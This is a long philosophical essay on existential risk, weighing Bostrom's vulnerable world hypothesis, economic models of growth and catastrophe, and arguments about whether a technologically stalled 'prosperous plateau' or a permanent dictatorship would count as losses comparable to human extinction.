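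Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, the police can't reliably stop small groups from doing things almost everyone opposes, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output for over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction, so the hypothesis could be true without implying an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

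If the hypothesis is true, a society that stops developing technology before drawing a black ball avoids the danger, but one that stops just after keeps the danger and gives up on inventing a defence. Bostrom accepts that people can close some vulnerabilities by developing affordable protection, but he thinks there may be no protection against others.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that nearly every dangerous invention has an antidote. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and stronger immune systems could each help against engineered pathogens. On this view, the danger comes mainly from inventing a dangerous technology before its antidote. When researchers make many discoveries at once, the antidote is more likely to come first or at the same time, and faster progress shortens the time we spend exposed.

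In the essay's simplest case, the urn contains one black ball and its antidote, and drawing nothing means waiting on Earth for a natural catastrophe. If every century has the same value, drawing both balls is better than any finite wait because it gives an even chance of an endless future. But if we count only Earth's billion years, drawing both gives an expected 500 million years, which is much better than a million years with only natural risk but worse than the 630 million of a well-protected plateau. The argument also assumes that a civilization that has made every discovery is stable, which would be false if the urn contained even one black ball without an antidote.

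Random draws from an urn may be a poor model of invention. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that engineers build on existing and neighbouring technologies, so we could map the possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. A good map would make a safe plateau much more feasible, because people could develop the protection they needed and stop before anything too dangerous. But we may not be able to map far enough ahead. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, nobody could have predicted that quantum mechanics might lead to a nuclear war.

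The same two works raise concerns about global surveillance, which Bostrom considers as a general defence against black balls. According to the essay, governments have caused many of history's deadliest events, and the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian regimes also create people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A fictional character is weak evidence for how common such people would be. Bostrom had already written in 2013 that global monitoring without adequate safeguards could itself lead to permanent stagnation or a flawed realization.

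### Growth and total risk

Some economic models imply that faster technological progress makes humanity safer, even when new technology is dangerous. In the simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the risk of catastrophe at any moment depends only on the level of technology. If X is the risk added up over all future time, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). If technology stops improving while any risk remains, the risk continues forever, so X is infinite and the chance of surviving is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only extinction and similarly complete losses of human welfare as existential catastrophes, so stagnation isn't one in itself, but in this model it eventually leads to one.

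They illustrate this with a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The risk might have been lower then than now, but people would have to repeat the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialization. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

If technology keeps improving and eventually makes the world safe enough that X is finite, moving twice as fast through every level of technology halves the time spent at each one and therefore halves X, the total risk. If X falls from 2 to 1, the chance of survival rises from about 14% to 37%. Annual risk may rise at first because dangerous technologies arrive sooner, but people also leave them behind sooner.

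This doesn't explain why the world should become safe. In a 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner argued that rising wealth would make it so. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk rises and then falls, in what he called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have proposed for income and pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the implication for growth: it may be worth accepting a higher annual risk to reach the safer period sooner. But Aschenbrenner also found that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon becomes less productive, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

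Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about pathogens and AI blame technology. The 2024 paper makes risk depend directly on technology and claims that this model withstands the criticism. People in this model can still give up consumption for safety, and a planner who cares little about the distant future may eventually do so.

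Thorstad also objects that real societies may not choose well. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let others pay for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an advanced AI system's values might be locked in before anyone realized that consumption increases existential risk. In that case, perhaps nobody would make the necessary sacrifices.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal because safety doesn't keep up. Risk at time t equals the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1 + t)², where the second factor represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The effect of faster development therefore depends heavily on whether it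 speeds up vaccines and pathogens together or pathogens alone.

Faster growth may also make no difference to the total risk. A commenter on the post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that on the urn model, we would draw the same balls sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this can happen if developing a technology is itself dangerous, as with an experiment that might go wrong. Doing ten such experiments in one year is no safer than doing one a year for ten years, but stopping before the dangerous ones avoids their risk. If experiments are more dangerous when people do several at once, faster growth can increase the total risk, although better safety policy may outweigh this.

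A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say this rate remains positive as long as the existing state of technology carries any risk.

This is a strong argument against stopping at a dangerous level of technology, but a weaker one against the prosperous plateau. The model requires people to survive forever, and Earth will be habitable for only about another billion years. A constant risk of 1 in 10 billion per year would eventually be fatal, but the plateau would have a 90% chance of lasting until Earth becomes uninhabitable.

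The model also assumes that technology can improve without limit. At maturity, technology is already close to the maximum feasible, so a mature civilization has stopped improving too. If its risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per century, it would last about a million years on average, the same as a plateau with that risk. To last longer, it would have to become safer in some other way, for example by spreading across many stars.

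## Shared projects, inheritance and the worth of humanity

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. If humanity survives, others will outlive them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks why this matters so much. One answer is that the survivors could have enormously many flourishing descendants. But someone might want humanity to continue without caring how many people there are, just as they might want a language to survive without wanting everyone to speak it.

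The philosopher Robert Adams suggested a view of this kind in a 1989 passage that Bostrom quotes. Adams thinks people share a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects. The projects include making society more just, rewarding and peaceful, seeking scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding, and developing the arts and particular cultural traditions. They also include our interest in our children and grandchildren and our hope that they will have children and grandchildren of their own to care about. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty, and that even visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect.

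He also thinks the course of history matters in itself. We care about the shape of our whole lives as well as how happy we are at each moment, and he thinks we should care similarly about how the future develops out of the present. If everyone died and an equally large and happy population appeared somewhere else, knowing nothing about us, total wellbeing might be the same, but our projects would have ended.

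Bostrom concludes that Adams has a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes, because they would end or drastically curtail the human project. Early extinction clearly would, and so would the permanent dictatorship, which has as many people as the plateau but defeats the hope for a just society. But on the plateau, people can raise families, improve their institutions, write music and argue about philosophy for about 200,000 times as long as civilization has existed so far. Only the search for scientific knowledge might suffer badly.

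### The need for successors

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on our belief that other people will live after us. Boston Review's review of the book describes his "infertility scenario", which comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years, and the last humans are growing old. Scheffler thinks the knowledge that humanity is dying out would weaken people's sense that other things are worthwhile much more than the knowledge of their own mortality does. In this specific sense, he concludes, the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own survival.

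Some of the reasons are practical. A cancer researcher who discovered a cure would have few patients left to help, and someone who kept up a tradition would have nobody to teach it to. But people in the novel also hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age. Their despair is partly about their own future, so we can't treat all of it as concern for humanity.

If having successors is what matters, nearly everyone on the plateau would have them. Of its roughly 10¹⁶ people, only the last few billion, fewer than one in a million, would live without the prospect of others coming after them, as would the last generation of a mature civilization.

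Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, doubts that Scheffler's argument fully explains why extinction matters even to us. Our personal connection with later people and their traditions fades after a few generations, yet we look for asteroids that may not strike for thousands of years. Frick also discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's example of a drug that makes everyone infertile but so happy that they are more than compensated. Nobody's life loses its value overall, but Glover still thinks it would be wrong to let humanity end this way.

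Scheffler later gave a reason that doesn't depend on our attachments. According to *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024), Scheffler argued in 2018 that the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions where people can flourish. People can flourish on the plateau, but the chain eventually ends when Earth becomes uninhabitable. How bad this is depends on whether we want the chain to be as long as possible or mainly want not to be the people who break it.

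### Debts to the past

Bostrom suggests that we may have a duty to preserve what we inherited from our ancestors and pass it on to our descendants. If that inheritance consists of languages, art, knowledge and institutions, extinction leaves nobody to receive it, and the subsistence collapse destroys most of it. People on the plateau can pass on all of it, so they can fulfil this duty without ever reaching technological maturity.

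Ord makes a similar appeal to the past in *The Precipice*. He draws on Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We can't repay earlier generations for what they did for us, but we can do the same for later ones. Some projects, such as building a just world or understanding the universe, are also too large for any one generation to finish, so earlier generations relied on us to continue them.

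The philosophers Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction could wrong people who are already dead. As Fanciullo explains their view, people in the past made grave sacrifices for later generations, and those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living. The argument requires some later people, but not 10³². A soldier who died to protect his grandchildren's freedom has already given many people what he wanted to give them, and it would be strange to say, after a billion good years on the plateau, that he died for nothing.

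It would be different for an engineer who worked on rockets all her life so that people could one day live among the stars, because the plateau would defeat her purpose. But people in the past wanted incompatible things, and some hoped that their descendants would stay in the same village and keep the same faith. We can't fulfill all of their wishes, so the engineer's hopes give us a reason to try to reach the stars but don't by themselves make failure a catastrophe.

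Another way to connect us with the past is to treat human history as a single story. Bostrom calls it an epic that is far from its natural end. Frick discusses several philosophers who compare early extinction with the death of a young person. This comparison could also count against the plateau, since we would consider it tragic for someone to live to ninety without growing up. But James Lenman replies that a human life has a natural shape and a typical length, whereas the history of our species doesn't. Its "childhood" can only mean the time near its beginning. Frick agrees, and adds that humanity isn't a person who can lose anything by ending. Lenman's reply works equally well against the idea that people on the plateau have failed to grow up.

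Ord finds it useful to think of humanity as an agent that can have virtues and vices. He thinks we have been imprudent and impatient with our future, as a reckless teenager might be. These criticisms concern how people treat risks, so they can apply even if luck saves us, but not to an extinction that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. They also don't settle how to judge the plateau. Two societies could end up living in exactly the same way, yet one that stopped because the next technology was too dangerous might be prudent, while one that never bothered to find out what was possible might be complacent.

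### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Frick tries to explain why we should protect humanity in the distant future without assuming that additional happy people make the world better. He thinks humanity has final value because of its unique capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and its sense of history. People spend millions preserving rare species and work to keep dwindling languages alive, and they don't have to believe that losing them would make anyone worse off. On his view, valuing such a thing for its own sake includes wanting it to survive.

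Lenman had already rejected this kind of argument in 2002. He asked why, if white rhinos have final value but it isn't better to have more of them at once, it would be better to have more of them spread out over time. We may think jazz is wonderful without regretting that nobody played it in the sixteenth century. Humanity is bound to end eventually, and some generation will have the misfortune of being the last, so Lenman thinks it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later. On his view, early extinction is still terrible for the people it kills, but not because nobody comes after them.

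Frick replies that Lenman treats final value only as something to maximize, when we can also cherish or protect things without wanting more of them. Someone who wants Aboriginal Australian culture to survive needn't want it to have as many members as possible. Similarly, a person may be terrified of dying within five years but not mind that they weren't born five years earlier.

This seems a good reply for things that can last if people take care of them. But Frick accepts the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's point that we value a concert by savouring it, and don't necessarily want it to go on. If human history were like a concert, it could end well without lasting as long as possible. Human history seems more like a language, because each generation can pass it on.

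Frick's argument therefore doesn't depend on how many people live at the same time, but it does concern how long humanity lasts. A mature civilization might survive for a trillion years, a thousand times as long as the plateau, so the plateau would lose 99.9% of the value of survival if that value were proportional to time. But Frick denies that humanity's final value is a reason to want it to exist for as long as possible. That value gives each generation a reason to protect what exists. People living as the Sun grew brighter would have a strong reason to leave Earth, which might be possible without maturity, and we have some reason now to make it possible for them. But the argument doesn't imply that losing humanity in a billion years would be comparable to losing it now.

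Frick also considers what has to survive. He imagines that each generation lays eggs and disappears before they hatch, so nobody knows anything about earlier people. The species continues, but without relationships between parents and children, cultural traditions or a sense of history. The plateau keeps all three. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), the journal version of the dissertation's argument, Frick says that we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, rather than that it "grimly soldiers on". This gives him a reason to think the dictatorship is much worse than the plateau.

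### Adding humanity's value to welfare

Fanciullo points out that anyone who values humanity for its own sake must also care about the welfare of future people. Otherwise, they might have to approve of a future in which everyone is miserable. But if we add humanity's final value to total welfare, the plateau can still be a catastrophe.

With linear value, the wellbeing on the plateau is again worth 1 and that of a mature civilization 10¹⁶. Let H be the value of humanity's continued existence, which both futures secure in full. Compared with the mature civilization,

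loss from extinction = 10¹⁶ + H,

loss from the plateau = 10¹⁶ − 1.

The plateau loses more than half as much value as extinction unless H is greater than about 10¹⁶. To deny that the plateau is an existential catastrophe, one would therefore have to think that humanity's existence is worth more than all the happiness in the mature civilization. Frick avoids this because he thinks we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. Without that claim, giving humanity final value makes extinction worse but has almost no effect on how we should judge the plateau.

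Fanciullo also argues that the two kinds of value conflict. If all future lives were barely worth living, almost everyone who values humanity would prefer this to extinction. If all future lives were slightly worse than nothing, they would presumably prefer extinction. If the good lives were replaced with bad ones one at a time, extinction would become better at some point. But if humanity has value of its own, this would happen only after the bad in people's lives outweighed the good.

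For example, suppose there will be 1,000 future people, 496 with lives worth 1 and 504 with lives worth −1. Their total welfare is −8. If humanity's existence is worth 10, the future is still worth 2, so we should prefer it to extinction. Fanciullo finds such results implausible and argues that we can avoid them only by placing arbitrary limits on when humanity's value counts. He concludes that we should explain why extinction is bad in terms of welfare alone. If he is right, whether the plateau is a catastrophe depends again on how we count additional lives.

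The example doesn't seem decisive, because people often accept small losses of welfare to preserve something they value. Judging outcomes by welfare alone also has problems. The philosopher Owen Clifton argues in the abstract of a 2025 paper that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Total happiness therefore can't explain why it would be terrible to lose the utopia but not the dystopia. A permanent dictatorship that ruled enough contented people would also contain more total happiness than the plateau.

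Valuing humanity without multiplying by the number of future people also changes the priority we should give to small risks. Suppose that losing humanity would be as bad as the deaths of ten billion people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives, which could justify a very large effort. Reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 lives. On Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate, the same tiny reduction is worth 100 million lives. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have replied that appeals to the value of humanity itself don't support strong longtermism.

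### What has to survive

Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that Frick's view is unclear until we know what humanity is. If it is all human beings collectively, there can be only one of it, so his claim that we can value it without wanting more instances makes little sense. If he means individual human beings, we could apparently respect their value without creating more, and humanity would die out. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this conclusion.

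She compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants to preserve a forest needn't plant others, but they do need to replace the trees that die. This seems to support Frick's view. We have to create enough people to keep humanity going, though it's unclear how many that is. A billion people are surely enough, so a larger civilization has no advantage in this respect.

Finneron-Burns also describes three ways humanity might end while human beings survive. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In the last, every human life is wretched. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. Bostrom defines humanity more broadly, as Earth-originating intelligent life, which gives different results.

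| Future | Does humanity survive for Bostrom? | Does it survive for Finneron-Burns? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence collapse | Yes | Doubtful, if people never recover their culture and learning |
| Prosperous plateau | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship | Yes | Only if its subjects flourish |
| Mature civilization of human beings | Yes | Yes |
| Mature civilization of emulations alone | Yes | No |

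People on the plateau can still progress in art, philosophy and justice, so the plateau seems to pass her test even if, as she suspects, many people would include the capacity to progress in what has to survive. Humanity also existed for many thousands of years while tools barely changed, which would be hard to explain if it required steady technological progress.

Finneron-Burns thinks it is no better for intelligent life to continue without any human beings than for humanity to go extinct. On this view, a civilization of emulations could have mature technology and 10⁵⁴ years of happy life and still be as great a loss as early extinction, while the plateau would involve no comparable loss. She also discusses Derek Shiller's opposing argument that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds, because they would live much better lives than ours.

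She includes human bodies because we feel a kinship with our own kind. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter to us even if it wouldn't matter from the point of view of the universe. Similarly, the philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that nobody can decide to cherish a thing only until something better comes along. Someone who cherishes humanity in his sense might refuse to replace it with anything, however happy the replacement would be.

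But people could also feel kinship with emulations that remembered their childhoods, told the same jokes and continued the same traditions. Adams's projects could continue among such minds, and the people who became emulations might believe they had survived. So someone who cares more about humanity than about total happiness can still disagree with Finneron-Burns about which futures preserve humanity.

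### Religious and cosmic purposes

Bostrom suggests that if God created the human species, he might be displeased if we destroyed his masterpiece or let it come to irreparable harm. Greaves writes that premature extinction might be enormously bad for reasons other than welfare, and cites Stefan Riedener's work on existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective as an example.

Thomists follow the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, who thought people's natural inclinations point to what is good for them. People are inclined to preserve their lives, to have and raise children, to live in society, and to seek the truth about God. Early extinction would end all of this. Someone who starts from Aquinas's list seems to have little reason to think the plateau a comparable loss, since people can raise children and worship God without interstellar travel. A Christian who believes that God wants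 people to spread life through space might disagree, but that is an additional belief that the love of God doesn't obviously require.

Ord gives humans a similar role without relying on religion, by appealing to our cosmic significance. If we are the only moral agents who will ever exist, nobody else can choose what is right or try to make the universe better. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Ord calls this capacity an "upward force" that would vanish from the world if we failed.

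Unlike the appeals to inheritance and virtue, this argument seems to give a direct reason to want more than the plateau. People on the plateau are moral agents, so they can still make things better, but only on Earth. If we are responsible for the whole universe, they can do very little of what is needed.

But the size of the loss depends on what there is to improve. If other planets contain suffering animals, people on the plateau can't help them, which would be a serious loss. If the galaxy is empty, it contains no injustice and no one to rescue, and people on the plateau can already appreciate its beauty through a telescope. Filling it with good lives could make it better, but someone who thinks this is important is again relying on the value of large numbers.

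### People who never exist

The theories so far are meant to explain why extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. Some contractualists doubt that it is wrong for any further reason. On T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the objections based on pain, death and trauma.

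Under contractualism, causing early extinction by killing eight billion people is still a grave wrong. But if everyone freely took Glover's drug and it more than made up for any distress, nobody would seem to have a complaint, even though humanity would end. Anyone who shares Glover's judgment that this would be wrong therefore needs something besides contractualism to explain why.

The plateau gives people even less to complain about, because it kills nobody and leaves every generation but the last with successors. Some might object to how it came about, for example if a government imprisoned scientists to stop their research or banned a cure for a patient's disease. These complaints may be serious, but the number of people who might have lived in space doesn't make them more so.

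Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Frick and Finneron-Burns both assume that merely possible people can't be harmed by never existing. If this assumption is false, people who would have lived in a mature civilization might have a complaint against the plateau. But contractualists don't simply add up everyone's complaints, so 10³² complaints needn't make the plateau 10³² times as objectionable as one would. Every possible future, including any with a mature civilization, also leaves out countless people who could have existed, so we can't choose between futures on that basis alone.

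### A search without an end

Adams calls the quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding "potentially endless", so people on the plateau may be unable to continue some of his projects fully. They can't send probes to other stars or build the largest possible particle accelerators, and they may never answer questions that a mature civilization could. If knowledge is also good in itself, this loss doesn't depend on how many people would have shared the knowledge.

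How serious this is depends partly on why the search matters. If people mainly want to take part in an ongoing inquiry, the plateau may be enough for them. They can study mathematics, history, ecology and philosophy for a billion years, and there will probably always be something they don't know. A mature civilization might even be worse off in this respect, because it could eventually answer every question that experiments can settle. But if people mainly want the answers, part of Adams's project can never be completed on the plateau.

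Since Adams cares about how history develops, it also matters why the search stops. If a world government closed the universities and burned their libraries, scientists would have reason to think it had betrayed the work of everyone before them. If they were instead free to study whatever they liked but found that the next experiment needed more energy than Earth could supply, they would be disappointed, much as astronomers might be that some galaxies are too distant for their light ever to reach us. Even if the two societies had equally advanced technology, Adams would have much more reason to condemn the one that burned the libraries.

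Even if we consider only the lost answers, they would have to be worth a great deal for the plateau to be a loss comparable to extinction. Extinction ends every part of the project, whereas families, art, the pursuit of justice and much of science continue on the plateau. For the plateau to be 50% as great a loss, the discoveries it rules out would have to be worth as much as everything that continues. At a threshold of 90%, they would have to be worth nine times as much. Someone who thinks the greatest discoveries matter more than anything else could accept this, but Adams lists science alongside justice, art and our hopes for our grandchildren, and doesn't rank it above them.

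## Freedom, knowledge and other goods a future can lack

Total wellbeing can't easily explain what is wrong with the permanent dictatorship. Its billion subjects are healthy and well fed for a billion years, and if the value a future can have is capped at a low enough level, this is close to the best possible future. Bostrom allows another explanation, since one of his flawed realizations contains vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. He doesn't say what the ingredient is, but freedom is an obvious candidate.

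### Life without freedom

How much freedom the subjects lose depends on what freedom is. If people are free as long as nobody interferes with them, a lenient regime might leave its subjects fairly free. They could marry whom they liked and read what they liked, as long as the rulers didn't object. But philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if nobody ever uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, every subject of the dictatorship is unfree for life, and so is everyone born later. Many people would also consider the regime an insult to human dignity, because it looks after adults as a farmer looks after livestock.

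The dictatorship is a flawed realization only if it secures a small part of the value people could have had, so freedom would have to account for much of that value. Suppose a subject can join a revolt that will free her if it succeeds and kill her painlessly if it fails. If she would join whenever the chance of success was above 50%, an unfree life is worth half as much to her as a free one. If she would join whenever it was above 10%, an unfree life is worth a tenth as much, and losing her freedom was 90% as bad for her as dying would have been. If everyone felt as she does, the dictatorship would meet Greaves's 90% threshold when compared with a free society of the same size, however large or small.

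People have joined revolts with worse odds, though they often fought for their children as well as themselves. Far more people have spent their lives under tyrants without rebelling, and many of them would presumably say that their families and friendships made life worth living. If freedom is one good among others and losing it removes 90% of life's value, then freedom is worth nine times as much as everything else in life combined, which is hard to believe.

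A large loss is more plausible if freedom affects what other goods are worth. Praise means little if the person giving it would go to prison for criticizing you. A marriage is worth less if neither partner could refuse it, and so is a novel written to please a censor. Losing freedom could then remove much of the value of other goods, even if freedom does not outweigh them. But some goods, such as a parent's love for a small child, would keep most of their value, so a loss of half the total value seems easier to defend than a loss of 90%.

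### The loss of political life

Bostrom plots world population over the last century to show how little we can learn about existential catastrophes from past disasters, and remarks that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust barely show up on the graph. In *Calamity Theory*, Schuster and Woods (2021) object to this way of looking at history. In the first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they criticize Bostrom's classification for treating genocide as a local risk rather than an existential one.

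Schuster and Woods draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories in which totalitarian regimes tested changes in human nature. They take from her the idea that people can permanently lose their access to politics, and they argue that losing one's political being means losing one's existential condition. They add that those who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good and install another. This would fit even Bostrom's own definition, since it permanently constrains what humanity can become.

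Bostrom's point about the graph was that existential catastrophes are especially bad because they destroy the future, not because they would cause a dip in population. Still, his critics are right that population can't measure this kind of loss, because the permanent dictatorship would cause no dip.

This argument supports calling a permanent dictatorship existential, but it is weaker as a case for calling every genocide existential. Even after the worst genocides, most of the world's people kept whatever political life they had, so a category that included every genocide would no longer be limited to events that ruin the entire future. Leaving genocide out of the category doesn't make it any less evil or urgent to prevent. "Existential" can also refer here either to the conditions for a fully human life or to humanity's survival. The dictatorship's subjects have lost some of those conditions,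 but they have not lost everything, as the victims of extinction have.

Suppose the regime uses drugs or brain implants until nobody wants a say in anything. The subjects are content and wouldn't join a revolt at any odds, so by the earlier test nothing is lost. The same is true on a theory that says people's lives go well when they get what they want. But for someone who follows Arendt, this is the worst case, because the regime has finally succeeded in changing human nature. I think most people would agree with her to some extent, since they would refuse such a drug even if they knew they would be glad of it afterwards. They must then accept that a loss can be enormous even if nobody who lives with it minds.

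### How likely is a permanent dictatorship?

How hard we should try to prevent a dictatorship also depends on how likely it is to last. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics website Econlib in 2005, argued that succession is a weak point of totalitarian regimes. While free countries exist, a regime must expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences or fall behind its rivals. He therefore thought the main dangers were movement toward a world government and technologies that help solve the succession problem. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists other obstacles. The regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

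A regime with mature technology might overcome all of these. Its ruler might never grow old, and it could watch everyone all the time. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more, though he admitted this involved guesswork. A thousand years is only a millionth of the time Earth may have left, so most of the regimes covered by his estimate might eventually fall. But if permanent regimes made up a tenth of that 5%, the risk would average about 1 in 2,000 per century, five times Ord's estimate of all natural existential risk.

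### Justice

Extinction is harder to judge in terms of justice because an empty world contains no injustice. If all that matters is avoiding injustice, extinction is better than the dictatorship and at least as good as any other future. If it is good in itself for people to treat each other justly, extinction and the dictatorship are both great losses. Adams's view is closer to the second, since he counts the hope for a more just society among humanity's shared projects.

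A just society may need a certain amount of technology. According to Hecker's *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), Arendt believed that some people could once be free only by ruling others through violence, and that technology rather than modern political ideas had changed this. If she was right, the subsistence collapse could make serfdom or slavery hard to escape while people farmed without machines. Survivors who foraged in small bands might do better, because many such bands have been fairly equal. People on the plateau already have the machines, so they don't need technological maturity to live justly.

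Talking about humanity as a whole can also hide injustice. Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that others now fear from climate change. They also quote the activist Winona LaDuke, who says more than 2,000 Indigenous nations in the western hemisphere have gone extinct. A people's loss of its language and laws can be total and permanent, even if industrial civilization recovers elsewhere, without being an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

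### Knowledge and achievement

Perfectionists hold that a life or a society is good to the extent that it develops human capacities and achieves excellent things, whether or not this makes anyone happier. They may value knowledge, art, athletic skill and deep friendships for their own sake.

A civilization on the plateau can continue much of the search for knowledge, but it must eventually stop inventing, because if it kept improving its technology it would reach maturity. Invention also ends at maturity. A civilization that took a million years to mature and then lasted for a trillion would spend only about a millionth of its history inventing things. In both futures, people spend nearly all their time with technology that has stopped improving, although the mature civilization knows far more.

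Achievement depends on difficulty as well as results. If a machine could prove any theorem in a second, proving one by hand might feel more like finishing a crossword than making a discovery. It could still be an achievement, just as climbing a mountain is an achievement even if a helicopter could land on the summit. So technological maturity may make what people do less important without making it worthless.

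Some perfectionists care more about the greatest achievements than about the total. In a 2007 essay that Schuster and Woods discuss, Bostrom counted minds at least two standard deviations above the current human maximum as one sign of leaving the plateau. If ability follows a normal distribution even at its extremes, the most able of 8 billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above average, and the most able of the plateau's 10¹⁶ people would be about 8.2. Chance alone would therefore produce somebody almost as far above today's best as Bostrom requires. Nobody knows whether the distribution extends that far, and a mature civilization could make such minds common. But if a few supreme achievements matter most, we can't assume that the plateau would lack them.

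Art may depend even less on technology. Schuster and Woods repeat a story that Picasso, on seeing the Palaeolithic paintings at Lascaux, said, "We have invented nothing." They argue that people on a plateau could keep deepening their experience through art, and that artificial intelligence might diminish human experience in some ways. Their argument is a good reason to think life on the plateau could be very rich, but it doesn't show that a mature civilization would have less or worse art. A perfectionist who adds up everyone's achievements will still prefer the future with 10¹⁶ times as many people.

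### Animals and wild nature

Schuster and Woods complain that Bostrom's existential risks concern only humans. This is a fair criticism of his 2002 paper, but by 2013 he thought that we might have responsibilities to animals on Earth and possibly elsewhere. So he suggested that a mature civilization could be flawed if it left wild animals to suffer.

Helping wild animals could matter enough to make the plateau a catastrophe even if no one ever settled space. If a trillion wild vertebrates were alive at any time, they would live a total of 10²¹ years over a billion years, while a billion people on the plateau would live 10¹⁸. Suppose every animal year contains suffering that only mature technology could relieve, and relieving a year of it is worth a hundredth of a good year of human life. If a mature civilization stayed on Earth and helped all these animals, the good this did would be ten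 times the good in the lives of its billion people. Staying on the plateau would therefore lose 91% of the total value. If a mature civilization had only a 10% chance of helping, the expected loss would be 50%.

All these figures are open to dispute. Many wild animals may have good lives, and we don't know how to compare a mouse's pain with a person's happiness. But the calculation doesn't depend on how long the future lasts, because the animals outnumber the people by a thousand to one throughout. Oddly, it also implies that the dictatorship could be better than the plateau if its rulers, who have the technology to help animals, happened to care about them.

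Valuing wild nature can lead to the opposite conclusion. To end most suffering from hunger, disease and predators, people might have to manage every forest and sea or redesign the animals in them. Someone who values wilderness because nobody arranged it would see this as destroying it. They might even think nature would be better off without us. Bostrom leaves open whether biodiversity has final value.

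### Keeping or changing human nature

Bostrom argues that permanently losing any chance to transform human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". He sees no reason to think that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is what matters, and he thinks a transformation might be very desirable, depending on what we became. Beard and Torres point out in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that the first wave of research on existential risk rested on an explicitly transhumanist worldview, which favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. But people who don't share this worldview could accept part of his argument. If dementia and some kinds of cruelty have biological causes, never being able to treat them would be a serious loss.

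Bostrom expects people to disagree about such futures, and he cites the American writers Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass, who see the transformation itself as the danger. Fukuyama's worry is largely political. He thinks equal rights rest on a nature all humans share, so creating people with much greater abilities could undermine equality. Kass doubts that much longer lives would be better, because he thinks knowing we will die helps us take life seriously.

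On Hecker's reading, Arendt and the philosopher Günther Anders go further and hold that the word "human" has meaning only under certain conditions, such as being born, dying, and living among people who differ from us. Even the wish to overcome our limits, they argue, makes sense only because we have them. If we could change everything about ourselves, we would have no fixed basis for wanting anything.

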